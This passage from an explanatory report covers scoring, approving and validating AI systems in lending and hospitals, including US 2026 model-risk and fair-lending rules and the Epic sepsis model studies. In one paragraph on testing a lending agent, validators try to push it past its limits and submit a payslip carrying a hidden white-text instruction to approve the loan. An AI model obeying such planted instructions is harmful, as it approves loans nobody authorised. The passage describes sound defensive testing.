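| Drafting assistant gets a fact wrong | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The drafting assistant is far more sophisticated than the payment agent, and nobody can fully predict what it will write. But an employee reads each memo before using it, and a bad one wastes only a few minutes. The payment agent is completely predictable, but that doesn't prevent losses if someone has tampered with its data. Suppose a fraudster changes the bank details of several large suppliers on a Friday evening. By Monday the agent could have paid 400 invoices averaging €4,000, or €1.6 million in total, while following its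 rules every time. The OCC uses a similar pair of systems to make the same point.

Each possible failure should be scored separately, and a system should take the score of its worst one. A false alarm from the sepsis alert might score only 3 or 4, because a doctor sees the warning and can dismiss it. A missed case would score higher, because no warning appears for anyone to review. Likewise, the delivery vehicle's score should be based on a collision, which its operator can't prevent, rather than on a blocked road.

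The totals are only a rough ranking. A system with 9 points isn't three times as dangerous as one with 3, and adding the points lets a low mark in one column offset a high mark in another. A sensible threshold for board attention therefore has two parts, such as a total of at least 7 and the full 3 points for consequence. Under that rule, the lender's agent, the vehicle and the sepsis alert go to their boards. The payment agent scores higher than the alert, but a senior executive can approve it because the lender could absorb the loss. If the lender removed the €5,000 cap on transfers, a single fault in the same program could endanger the company, and the payment agent would go to the board.

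Meghji proposes a simpler scheme with three tiers. The top one is for anything that directly touches credit decisions, money-laundering controls, capital or customer outcomes, and the middle one is for systems that inform important human decisions. This takes a day or so once the list exists, which is a real advantage for a small bank. As a filter for the board it is too coarse, since almost any customer chatbot could land in the top tier. A hospital that borrowed the scheme would put its sepsis alert in the middle, because a doctor makes the decision. (Bank model guidance has its own measure of importance, materiality, which mainly determines how much testing a model gets.)

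If more systems meet the threshold for board review than the board has time to review, the board can meet more often or delay some deployments. Raising the threshold to shorten the list would not reduce the risk.

### What the board approves

Directors who approve a lending agent also need to agree on what it may do, how much error they will tolerate, when it must stop, and who is responsible for it.

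According to Morrison Foerster, a record of permitted use may state what the system is and isn't designed to do, who or what can start it, which data and systems it can reach, which actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. At the lender, the agent might be allowed to decide personal loans of up to €15,000 but not to change the terms of existing loans. It could read credit files and payslips but nothing else about the applicant, and it would pass a case to a loan officer when the documents disagree. Engineers should enforce these limits by withholding access, because an agent with no credentials for the existing-loans database can't alter it, whatever its instructions.

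The board is also deciding how closely people will supervise the system. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) propose basing this on the risk score. At medium and high risk, people would take an active part in each decision; at low risk, they would only monitor the system. That would suit the lender, though it would require more staff. It would not work for the delivery vehicle, which is high-risk and brakes faster than anyone could approve the action. Kandikatla and Radeljić acknowledge that human review can cause delay in emergencies. For systems like the vehicle, the board has more influence by limiting what the system is allowed to do. It can restrict the vehicles to certain streets, speeds and weather, and relax those restrictions as evidence comes in.

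The board should express the error it will tolerate as a number of people as well as a percentage. Suppose the agent refuses 4,000 applicants a day and the directors would accept 0.5% of those refusals being wrong. That is 20 people a day, or about 7,300 a year. Some directors will find the yearly figure harder to accept than the daily one, and they should debate the limit before launch. A target of zero is not useful, because no lender has ever met it, with or without AI.

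The company must also be able to measure the number. Loan officers could make fresh decisions on a random sample of refused applications. If the true error rate were 0.5%, a sample of 50 would contain no wrong refusals about 78% of the time, so finding none would be weak evidence that the rate is lower. With a sample of 600, the chance of finding none falls to about 5% (0.995^600). Directors who are told that a spot check found no errors should ask how many cases it covered.

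An average can also hide severe harm to a small group, such as applicants with weekly payslips. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, monitoring under the OCC's framework may cover both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. So the board could set the overall rate and name a few events that it wants to hear about even if they happen once, such as refusing a loan on grounds that lending law forbids.

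Conditions for stopping the agent should be specific enough that a junior employee can tell when one has been met. For example, the agent might have to stop if its records fail to save, if loan officers reverse more than twice the usual number of refusals in a week, or if the refusal rate jumps. If the agent normally refuses 40% of 10,000 daily applicants, chance alone will rarely move that rate by more than about one percentage point. If the rate reaches 43% one day, somebody should find out why before the agent refuses another 4,000 people, even though the cause may be harmless, such as an advertising campaign that attracted different applicants. The board should agree on these conditions before launch, before anyone's bonus depends on the agent.

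The owner should be one named executive. At the lender, this is the head of consumer lending. A committee makes a poor owner because each member can reasonably assume that another is watching. If the owner leaves, a successor should accept the limits in writing by a fixed date, and the approval should lapse if nobody does. The owner shouldn't have the final say on the score because they have an obvious interest in a low one.

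### Scoring again after a change

The OCC's framework suggests a bank may assess each use before deployment and again when material changes occur. Deciding which changes are material is hard because an agent's supplier may update the underlying model every few weeks, and a full reassessment each time would soon become a formality.

A workable rule is to score a system again whenever a change could alter any of the answers behind its score. A new model version that does the same job with the same permissions goes into the log, and the validators decide how much to retest. New data, a new purpose or access to another system requires a new score, as do some changes that don't involve software. For example, if the delivery company asks each operator to watch thirty vehicles instead of ten, oversight gets worse even though the vehicles haven't changed. A fixed yearly review should catch small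 changes that never looked material on their own.

### How the sorting goes wrong

The simplest failure is that a system never gets onto the list. Managers may not know that a product contains AI, or may know and want to avoid the paperwork, and staff may use chatbots through personal accounts. Someone has to compare the list with other records to find what is missing. Payments to suppliers, network traffic to AI services and the register of who can access which database will reveal systems that nobody declared. A department with no entries is suspicious. Customers are sometimes the first to expose a gap, when they complain about a decision that no team recognises as its own. People are more likely to declare a forgotten system if the company doesn't punish them for declaring it late.

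Scores can also be too low, by accident or on purpose. Suppose the lender's managers want to keep the agent away from the board, so they hire ten people to approve its 10,000 daily decisions and fill in the form again. The agent now gets 2 points instead of 3 because it only prepares actions, and 1 instead of 3 because a person checks every output. The total drops from 9 to 6, below the line for board attention, although ten people can't properly review that many cases. Whoever checks the score should compare the number of reviewers with the workload. Managers could also lower the score by splitting the agent into a document reader, a scoring tool and a letter writer, and scoring each one separately.

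Companies rarely publish their scores, so it is hard to know how often they do this, but there are ways to detect it. If 30 systems score 6 and only two score 7, people are probably setting scores to stay under the threshold. Validators can rescore a random sample without seeing the original scores, and large differences that mostly run in one direction point to a problem. Incidents are also evidence, because a system in the lowest tier shouldn't keep appearing in complaints. Meghji recommends writing the criteria down before classifying anything, so that the bank can defend its choices to an examiner. Having written criteria also makes it harder to adjust them to suit a favourite project.

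Autonomy that grows after approval is harder to spot, because each step can be reasonable. The drafting assistant, for example, starts with 3 points. Staff like it, so the lender lets it draft replies to customers. The drafts are good, so someone adds a button that sends them. Few people still edit the routine ones, so the team lets the assistant send those itself. In time, "routine" comes to include agreeing to payment holidays for borrowers who have fallen behind. A mistake could now put thousands of people in default, and the assistant would score 9. The board was never consulted, because nobody had proposed an unsupervised system that changes loan terms.

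Most of the evidence that an assistant has more autonomy than its record states is in its access rights and its reviewers' workload. An auditor can compare what the assistant's credentials let it do with what its approval record permits, which in this case would be internal memos. Managers can track the share of outputs that take effect without a person changing them, and the number each reviewer handles per day. If both rise for several months while the recorded level of autonomy stays the same, the record is probably out of date.

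## Validating credit models and agents

Before a board can rely on a limit such as "no more than 0.5% of refusals wrong", somebody has to test whether the lender's agent can keep to it. The lender has to validate both the credit score model, which estimates how likely each applicant is to default, and the agent, which reads the payslips, requests the score and sends the letter. Banks have tested credit score models for decades, but people have far less experience of testing agents. Testing the model alone isn't enough, because the agent may give it the wrong income.

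### What makes a validator independent

Whoever assigns validation work should look at what each person did on the project as well as which team they work in now. An engineer who suggested half of the model's inputs and then moved to the validation team would still be checking their own ideas.

Pay can also bias validation. If the head of consumer lending earns a bonus for launching the agent by June and also sets the validators' pay, even an honest validator who is unsure about a finding may leave it out. Outside consultants have the same problem if that executive hires them and they want another contract, so the head of risk or a board committee should hire them instead.

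Validators also need their own evidence. If they rerun the builders' tests on the builders' data, they will mostly reproduce the builders' results, including any mistakes. For example, if the test files contained only monthly payslips, the agent could pass every rerun and still misread weekly pay. Validators who draw their own sample of raw applications and calculate the incomes by hand have a fair chance of catching this. Both teams may now use a language model to write their tests, and if they use the same model, both sets of tests may miss the same cases.

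Validation doesn't help if the business can ignore a bad result. A sensible rule is that serious findings block the launch until the builders fix them, unless someone senior to the system's owner overrules the validators in writing. The board committee should see every such decision. Directors can also ask what the validators made the builders change last year. If 40 validations led to no changes, the validators probably aren't looking very hard, though the builders may be excellent.

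### The design and the data

Validators of a credit model usually start with its conceptual soundness, meaning whether the method makes sense for the job. With a simple scorecard, they can check each input in turn, confirming, for example, that more missed payments raise the predicted risk. They can't do this for a machine-learning model with several hundred interacting inputs. For such models, the Federal Reserve suggests that measures of interpretability, or a comparison with other models, may be more practical than examining the theory. The lender's validators could build a scorecard with ten inputs and run both models on the same loans. If the complex model is barely more accurate, the lender gains little from using a model it can't explain.

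Data faults can make a bad model look excellent. Suppose the training records include how many times staff phoned each customer. Staff mostly call customers who are behind on their payments, so the number predicts default very well in old records, but it is always zero for a new applicant. Validators should check whether the lender would have known each input on the day of the decision.

A harder problem is that the lender only finds out whether approved applicants repay. The agent refuses about 4,000 people a day, and the lender gets no evidence about whether those refusals were right. One remedy is to lend to a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off. Suppose the model predicts that 75 of 500 such applicants (15%) will default, and only 40 do. That gap is more than four standard deviations, so the model is probably too pessimistic about people like them. If the lender loses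 an average of €4,800 per default, the experiment costs €192,000, before counting the interest from the 460 who repaid. Lenders can also buy credit bureau data on how refused applicants handled loans they got elsewhere, which is cheaper but leaves out everyone who got no loan.

Builders normally test a model on a random share of old loans held back from training. This catches a model that has memorised its training data, but the held-back loans come from the same years as the rest, with the same interest rates and job market. An out-of-time test is tougher because it uses later loans. For example, the builders might train on loans from 2021 to 2023, and the validators might test on loans from 2024 and 2025. Even this test can't include the most recent loans, because their results are not yet complete. If "default" means falling 90 days behind within a year, then in December 2026 the newest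 loans with complete results date from late 2025.

### When 480 borrowers default instead of 400

Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what happened. Suppose the model predicts a 4% default rate for 10,000 loans, fewer than this lender approves in two days. The lender expects 400 defaults and gets 480. If each loan defaults independently of the others, the standard deviation of the total is √(10,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 19.6. The gap of 80 is about 4 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in 10,000 such batches.

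Defaults are correlated because borrowers share an economy. When a large employer closes or interest rates rise, many people fall behind at once. If ρ is the correlation between the defaults of any two borrowers and n is the number of loans, the variance of total defaults is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if defaults were independent. With 10,000 loans, a correlation of 0.01 makes the variance about 101 times as large.

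| Correlation between any two loans | Standard deviation of total defaults | Size of an 80-default gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 19.6 | 4.1 standard deviations |
| 0.001 | 65 | 1.2 standard deviations |
| 0.01 | 197 | 0.4 standard deviations |

A correlation of 0.001 is too small to detect in two borrowers, but its effect adds up across the roughly 50 million pairs in 10,000 loans. The 480 defaults are good evidence that 4% was too low for these loans in this period, but only weak evidence that the model is faulty, because a bad year could have caused as many defaults even if the model was good. Either way, the lender has lost about €384,000 more than it planned for.

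To judge whether the economy or the model caused the extra defaults, validators can check which borrowers defaulted. Suppose 1,000 of the borrowers are paid weekly, and 96 of them defaulted when the model predicted 40, a difference of 9 standard deviations. Among the other 9,000, 384 defaulted when the model predicted 360, a difference of only 1.3 standard deviations. A recession that hit only hourly workers might explain some of the weekly-paid group's extra defaults, but a fault in how the system handles weekly pay is the first thing to check. Validators can also run the old scorecard on the same loans. If its predictions were wrong by a similar amount, the economy is the more likely cause.

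A credit model can predict the total number of defaults correctly and still be useless for deciding whom to refuse. Suppose a model puts 5,000 borrowers in a low-risk band with a predicted default rate of 2% and 5,000 in a high-risk band at 6%. It predicts 100 and 300 defaults, or 400 in all. If 200 people in each band default, the total is exactly right, but the high-risk borrowers were no more likely to default than the low-risk ones. Validators therefore also measure ranking, often as the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter had a worse score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, with ties counting as half. In this example, that probability would be 0.63 if the predicted rates were accurate, but it is actually 0.5, the same as if borrowers had been assigned to bands at random.

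### Watching for drift

Default data arrive up to a year late, and in a year the lender would approve more than two million loans. The lender therefore needs earlier signs of drift, which is a change in the inputs or in how they relate to default. One common measure is the population stability index, which compares the share of applicants in each score band with the share at validation. For each band, the validator multiplies the change in share by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old one, then adds up the results. If the shares of high-, middle- and low-risk applicants move from 20%, 30% and 50% to 30%, 30% and 40%, the index is about 0.06. Many lenders treat anything below 0.1 as stable and anything above 0.25 as a serious shift. These thresholds are only rules of thumb, and in this example the index stays below 0.1 even though the high-risk share has grown by half.

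The index also can't detect a change in what the inputs imply about repayment. Applicants may look the same as last year while the industry that employs many of them is about to lay people off. The share of new borrowers who miss their first payment is a better warning of such a change, and the lender can measure it within weeks.

### What approval rates of 45% and 60% show

Suppose the lender approves 45% of applicants from one ethnic group and 60% from another. The ratio of the two approval rates is 0.75. American employers have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign in hiring, and many lenders use the same threshold, but it is not a legal limit in lending.

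Whether the gap is real depends first on how many applicants are in each group. If the lender approved 18 of 40 applicants in one group and 24 of 40 in the other, the difference is about 1.4 standard errors and could easily be luck. With 4,000 applicants in each group and the same approval rates, the difference is more than 13 standard errors, which is too large to be luck.

Even a real gap may exist because the groups differ in income, existing debt or the size of loan they ask for. The ratio also doesn't show whether the lender wrongly refused anyone. Even at a ratio of 1, the lender could be refusing good borrowers in one group and accepting bad ones in the other. Validators should therefore compare predicted and actual defaults within each group. If the model predicts that 6% of borrowers in the first group will default and only 4% do, it overstates their risk, and the lender is probably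 refusing some of them wrongly.

They can then look for a version of the model that does less harm. Dropping one input might raise the ratio from 0.75 to 0.88 and barely change the accuracy. A lender that knows this and keeps the input will struggle to justify it.

### US disparate-impact rules in 2026

For decades, a gap like this could lead to a disparate-impact claim under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main US law against credit discrimination. Such a claim challenges a neutral policy that harms a protected group more than others and has no legitimate justification, whether or not anyone meant to discriminate. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now holds that the Act does not allow these claims, and its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), removed them from its regulation, effective 21 July 2026. Disparate treatment, treating people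 differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex, remains unlawful.

The CFPB argues mainly from the wording of the credit law. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under employment and housing laws, partly because those laws refer to the effects of an action. The CFPB finds no such wording in the credit law, and considers the 1970s committee reports that regulators had relied on too weak to make up for its absence. It also worries that, to avoid being sued, lenders might take race or sex into account when designing their policies.

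Opponents sent in most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal. Some pointed out that the Act requires courts to consider whether a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages, which suggests that some violations are not. Others cited the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which has held that the Act covers disparate impact. Several raised AI credit models, because intent is hard to prove when software makes the decision. This last objection seems the strongest in practice, however courts read the Act, because a model can learn from old data to mark down certain postcodes without anyone intending it.

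Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and its co-plaintiffs filed one on 27 May (NFHA, 2026). They did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and briefing won't finish until 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). The blog predicts that the dispute will reach the Supreme Court and says the CFPB's reading may well win there. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts group filed the other suit on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026).

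The CFPB had stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement even before July. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the agency told Congress this in the spring and said it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

A lender would still be unwise to stop testing. Mortgage lenders are also subject to the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims since 2015. HUD (2026), the federal housing department, proposed changing its own rules on such claims in January. It does not appear to have finished, and its rules can't overturn the Court's decision. States also have their own laws, and fourteen state attorneys general announced on 17 September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including those in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for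 Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). Lenders may still monitor outcomes by group, and may estimate group membership statistically where they don't record it, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). EU law still forbids indirect discrimination by race or sex in access to services.

Apart from its legal purpose, the test can reveal faults. If weekly-paid workers come disproportionately from one group, the payslip fault would show up as a sudden drop in that group's approvals, perhaps before anyone complained.

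### The American guidance of April 2026

The main US text on validation is the guidance that the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued on 17 April 2026, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. It replaced SR 11-7 and a 2021 statement on models used to detect money laundering. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the booklet its examiners had used for model risk.

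The new guidance is shorter and covers less. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets; the old threshold was $1 billion, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). A "model" must now be complex and rest on statistical, economic or financial theory, which leaves out spreadsheet arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules. The payment agent that can send €5,000 to a fraudster would not count as a model.

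Validation still has the three parts it had in 2011: conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. But the agencies removed much of the detail. Orrick lists several deleted passages, including those on checking computer code, early warning measures and override analysis (the study of how often staff overrule a model). Lenders therefore have to work out their own method for interpreting loan officers' reversals.

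The agencies kept the idea of effective challenge, which is critical analysis by people with expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. In 2011 the agencies said it depended on incentives, competence and influence. The new definition leaves out incentives, but the section on roles still mentions that developers and validators may have misaligned incentives.

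A bank may sometimes use a model before validation is complete. The agencies give an urgent business need as an example, and recommend that the bank pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected about them, and add controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. This exception is reasonable when, say, a sudden recession has made the old model useless, but it is easy to abuse because executives can describe any launch deadline as an urgent business need. For critical-risk AI, the board could require a cap and an end date for early use. The lender might allow 500 decisions a day for 60 days, after which the system stops unless the validators have finished. That would expose 30,000 applicants instead of 600,000.

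The guidance does not bind banks or cover generative or agentic AI. At an American bank, it would therefore cover the credit score model but not the agent that uses it. The agencies add in a footnote that the bank's own risk management should determine the controls on whatever the guidance leaves out. An opinion piece in American Banker complains that this leaves bankers to work out who is accountable when an agent's decisions have a disparate impact. A calmer post on the community blog of FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, argues that lending, credit reporting and supplier rules still apply to a generative system that decides loans, but that the bank no longer has a single framework under which to defend it.

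The agencies promised to publish a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". It was still planned on 9 July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and there was no sign of it by early December. Meanwhile, examiners had begun asking about AI in routine bank examinations by June, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), and the OCC's examiners have had their own framework for agents since November.

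### Whether validators need a separate department

The guidance's most debatable claim is that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is "rather than on organizational structure". The 2011 text, as Orrick summarises it, covered in detail separate reporting lines, validators' pay and their explicit authority to challenge developers.

There is a good case for the change. A bank can have a separate validation department whose staff don't understand the models and mostly check that the documents are complete. An expert from another modelling team might find more problems in a week. Small banks may have only two or three people who can read the code, and separating developers from validators could leave nobody competent to do the review. Orrick reports industry complaints that examiners had applied the old guidance more rigidly than its drafters intended, especially at community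 banks. In 2025 the OCC had to tell those banks that they did not need to validate every model every year.

Outsiders can hardly see how rigorous a validation is. A director can find out in five minutes who sets the validators' pay and whom they report to, but checking whether they tested the right things takes another expert and several weeks. Rigour also depends partly on that structure, because a validator who reports to the head of lending has a reason to skip a test that might delay the launch. If that happens, the report still looks thorough, and nobody learns about the missing test until the loans go bad.

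The agencies cite supervisory experience and industry feedback for the new approach, but do not compare banks that organised validation differently. Without that comparison, it makes sense to base the independence of validation on how much harm a model could do. A careful review by a colleague is enough for a model that forecasts how many staff a branch needs. The lender's agent, however, can wrongly refuse thousands of people before anyone notices, and a few validators who report to someone other than the head of lending cost little by comparison. A small lender that can't afford them can hire an outside validator through its board committee, or limit what the agent decides.

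### Models from a supplier

Many lenders buy credit scoring models from specialist firms that won't reveal their code or training data. The agencies accept this but still consider it important that the bank's own staff or an outside party validate the product. The bank should understand the model's design, data and performance, and keep checking its results against actual outcomes. If the supplier customised the model, the bank should also document, justify and evaluate the adjustments.

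A lender can learn a good deal about a supplier's credit model without seeing the code. It can send the supplier 20,000 of its own old applications, with the outcomes removed, and compare the scores with who defaulted. It can also change one input at a time and check whether the score moves in a sensible direction. The supplier's own validation report is useful background, but the supplier paid for it and the tests probably used other lenders' customers. A model that works well on mortgage applicants across a country may do badly on people who want to borrow €3,000 for a car repair.

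The best time to ask a supplier for test access, performance figures and notice of changes is before signing the contract, because the supplier has little reason to agree afterwards. In September 2026, US regulators proposed new guidance on managing risks from suppliers (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

### What changes for an agent

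Validators can test a credit score model on a file of old loans because the model takes in numbers and returns a number. An agent takes actions, which can go wrong in ways that old loans would not reveal. To test an agent, validators need a working copy of the lender's systems, filled with invented customers, so that its mistakes don't hurt anyone.

Validators should try to break the limits that the board set. They can tell the agent to approve €20,000 when its limit is €15,000, to open another applicant's file, or to change the terms of an existing loan. The limit is sound if the database rejects the request because the agent has no access, but if the agent merely declines, it might not decline next time. Validators should also submit documents designed to manipulate the agent, such as a payslip with a hidden instruction, in white text on a white background, to approve the loan.

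Validators also need to test the agent's sequence of actions, because individually harmless steps can cause harm together. If the credit bureau's system is down, for example, the agent might request a file, get nothing back, try again, and then treat the empty reply as a clean credit history. The decision might still be correct by luck, so validators have to read the whole sequence instead of just checking the result. Small error rates also accumulate. If an application takes six steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all six right only about 94% of the time. At 10,000 applications a day, about 585 would have at least one mistake.

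Agents built on language models can also give different answers to the same question. If the agent wrongly refuses a particular applicant in one run out of 50, a single test has a 98% chance of missing the fault. Twenty runs will miss it about two times in three, and it takes about 150 to cut the chance to 5%. The lender can't do that for every kind of applicant, but it could run 500 varied applications 20 times each. That is 10,000 runs, as many as the agent handles on a normal day. If 20 of the 500 applications get inconsistent decisions, the outcome may depend on luck for about 4% of applicants, or 400 people a day. Some of these will be borderline cases where either answer is defensible, and the lender could send them to a loan officer.

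Validators can also use repeated runs to test directly for discrimination. An agent that processes payslips has access to applicants' names, which a score model may never receive. Validators can submit 1,000 pairs of applications that are identical except for the name, with each name in a pair typical of a different ethnic group. Suppose the two decisions differ in 70 pairs, and the applicant with the majority-group name does better in 50 of them. Without bias, that number should be close to 35, and 50 is about 3.6 standard deviations higher. Such a result is much closer to evidence of disparate treatment than a ratio of approval rates is, so an American lender can take little reassurance from the CFPB's new rule.

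These results apply only to the version that the validators tested. The supplier of the underlying language model may change it without notice, and the agent could then behave differently even though the lender changed nothing. Where the supplier allows it, the lender should fix the agent to a named version, and its software should record the version with every decision. The lender should also run the agent every night on the same set of 1,000 stored applications. If about 10 decisions normally change from one night to the next and 30 change tonight, somebody has probably altered something, and the lender can send the agent's refusals to human review until the validators find the cause. Some of the stored applications should be new each month, and the engineers who tune the agent shouldn't see them, because they may end up tuning it to pass the test.

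Suppliers eventually retire old models, so a lender can stay on a fixed version only temporarily. It needs to know the retirement date early enough to validate the replacement. Otherwise, when the old version is retired, it will have to choose between using an untested agent and leaving 10,000 applications unprocessed.

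## Validating AI in hospitals and in machines that can injure people

A lender can test a credit model on its own past loans, but a hospital that buys a sepsis alert usually starts with the supplier's accuracy figures, which come from other hospitals' patients. According to *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, of 2,425 US hospitals that use predictive models, only 61% check accuracy on their own patients and 44% check for bias. Rural hospitals and those in deprived areas run these checks less often than well-funded ones.

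### The Epic sepsis model in Michigan

Epic Systems supplies patient record software to a large share of American hospitals. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals were using it by 2021, when researchers at the University of Michigan Medical School published what they described as its first independent validation. They ran the model on the records of about 38,500 stays at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%.

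Fierce Healthcare reported that the model flagged 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity) at the alert threshold the hospital used. It correctly left 83% of patients without sepsis unflagged (its specificity), and only 12% of its alerts were right. It scored 0.63 on the AUROC, medical researchers' name for the ranking measure that credit validators also use, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

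Much of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. According to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model could therefore get credit for "predicting" cases that doctors had already spotted. The Michigan researchers excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. They found that the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays. In 183 of those, or about one in 38, the patient had sepsis that staff had not treated promptly, so the alert provided information they needed.

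Epic replied that the researchers had used a low alert threshold and skipped the tuning a hospital should do before launch. A higher threshold would have given ward doctors fewer false alarms, but the model would have missed even more sepsis cases than the 67% it missed at the lower setting. Epic's point about tuning was stronger, and the company built local tuning into the next version.

### 1,812 alerts to find 231 patients

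Suppose a hospital admits 10,000 patients and 700 of them develop sepsis. With the sensitivity and specificity measured in Michigan, the results would look like this.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | 231 | 1,581 | 1,812 |
| No alert | 469 | 7,719 | 8,188 |
| Total | 700 | 9,300 | 10,000 |

About 13% of the alerts are correct (231 of 1,812), even though the specificity is 83%. So many patients don't have sepsis that the 17% of them who trigger an alert far outnumber the patients who do.

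The second row of the table is easier to misread. A supplier could truthfully advertise that 94% of patients without an alert don't have sepsis, but a hospital with no software would be right 93% of the time if it assumed that nobody has sepsis. The absence of an alert lowers a patient's risk only from 7% to 5.7%.

The share of correct alerts also depends on how common sepsis is. If only 200 of the 10,000 patients had it, the same model would flag 66 of them and raise 1,666 false alarms, so fewer than 4% of its alerts would be right. Sensitivity and specificity can also change between hospitals. The original model ranked patients less accurately in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive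 model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested it in two county emergency departments and found a sensitivity of 14.7% and a median warning time of zero. A later review by researchers at Northwell Health, covered by TechTarget, pooled 22 validations of Epic's prediction tools and put the sepsis model's average AUROC at 0.65, close to the Michigan result.

### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction tool that uses a different kind of model and that each hospital can tune on data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, though more than 100 organisations still ran the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. The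 old version ran unseen in the background on the same patients, and the new one performed better at every site.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
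| Sepsis cases too early for a reliable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The threshold row is the best argument for local testing. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set its alert at 14 on a scale of 0 to 100, while Emory could set it at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have caught fewer cases, probably far fewer, and staff would have seen no sign of this on the screen.

The last row affects how to read "60% sensitivity". The model can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The alert therefore caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of all cases.

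The share of alerts that are right also depends on how researchers count them. The 13% for Michigan counts each patient once and treats the alert as right if sepsis followed at any time during the stay. Counting every score above the threshold and requiring sepsis within four hours gives about one right in 69. Both figures are correct, and a supplier can choose which one to publish. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces their number but doesn't make them more accurate. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, which covers 31,951 hospital stays, gives similar results for the new version, with a sensitivity of 62% and 14.5% of alerts right.

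Some models perform well outside the institution that developed them. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a model developed at Duke University, on 205,005 encounters at four community sites, and its AUROC stayed between 0.906 and 0.960. But a hospital can't tell from marketing material whether the model it has bought will perform well at its own site.

None of these studies shows that the alerts save lives. They plausibly could, because each hour's delay in treating sepsis is associated with a 4% rise in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. When the new Epic model was right, its alert preceded clinicians' first sign of suspicion by a median of 1.4 hours at Emory and 7.1 hours at Michigan. But an early warning helps only if someone acts on it, and Wong and colleagues did not measure deaths.

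### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the model runs on current patients but clinicians don't see its output. The hospital compares the hidden alerts with what happened to each patient. This can reveal faults that tests on old records miss. A record may show a blood result at 9:00, when the nurse took the sample, although the result wasn't available until 9:50. A test on that record would give the model the result 50 minutes earlier than it would get it on the ward.

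A model can perform much worse in a silent trial than it did in development. *Artificial intelligence for vascular minimally invasive surgery* describes a model by Kwong and colleagues whose AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, no better than chance, in its first silent trial. The trial exposed the problems before clinicians used the model. The team fixed them, and the model then scored 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent data.

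A silent trial has to last long enough to include a useful number of sick patients. A hospital with 700 sepsis cases a year sees about 58 a month. If the alert catches 35 of those (60%), the true sensitivity could plausibly be from 48% to 73%. After three months and 175 cases, the range narrows to between 53% and 67% if the alert still catches 60%. The hospital should put its pass mark in writing before the trial starts, like the lender's conditions for stopping its agent.

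The silent trial should also record how often data are missing or late, and how often the model is run on patients it wasn't built for, as *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends for AI in heart drug therapy. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that there is no formal guidance on how to run a silent trial and that methods vary widely. A silent trial could mean two weeks on one ward, so directors should ask how many sepsis cases it included.

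A silent trial, in which staff don't see the alerts, can't show how nurses and doctors will respond to them, so the next step is a launch on one or two wards. Silent trials also aren't always practical. The four health systems in the Epic study already depended on sepsis alerts for patient care, so they could not hide both versions from staff to compare them.

### Results for smaller groups

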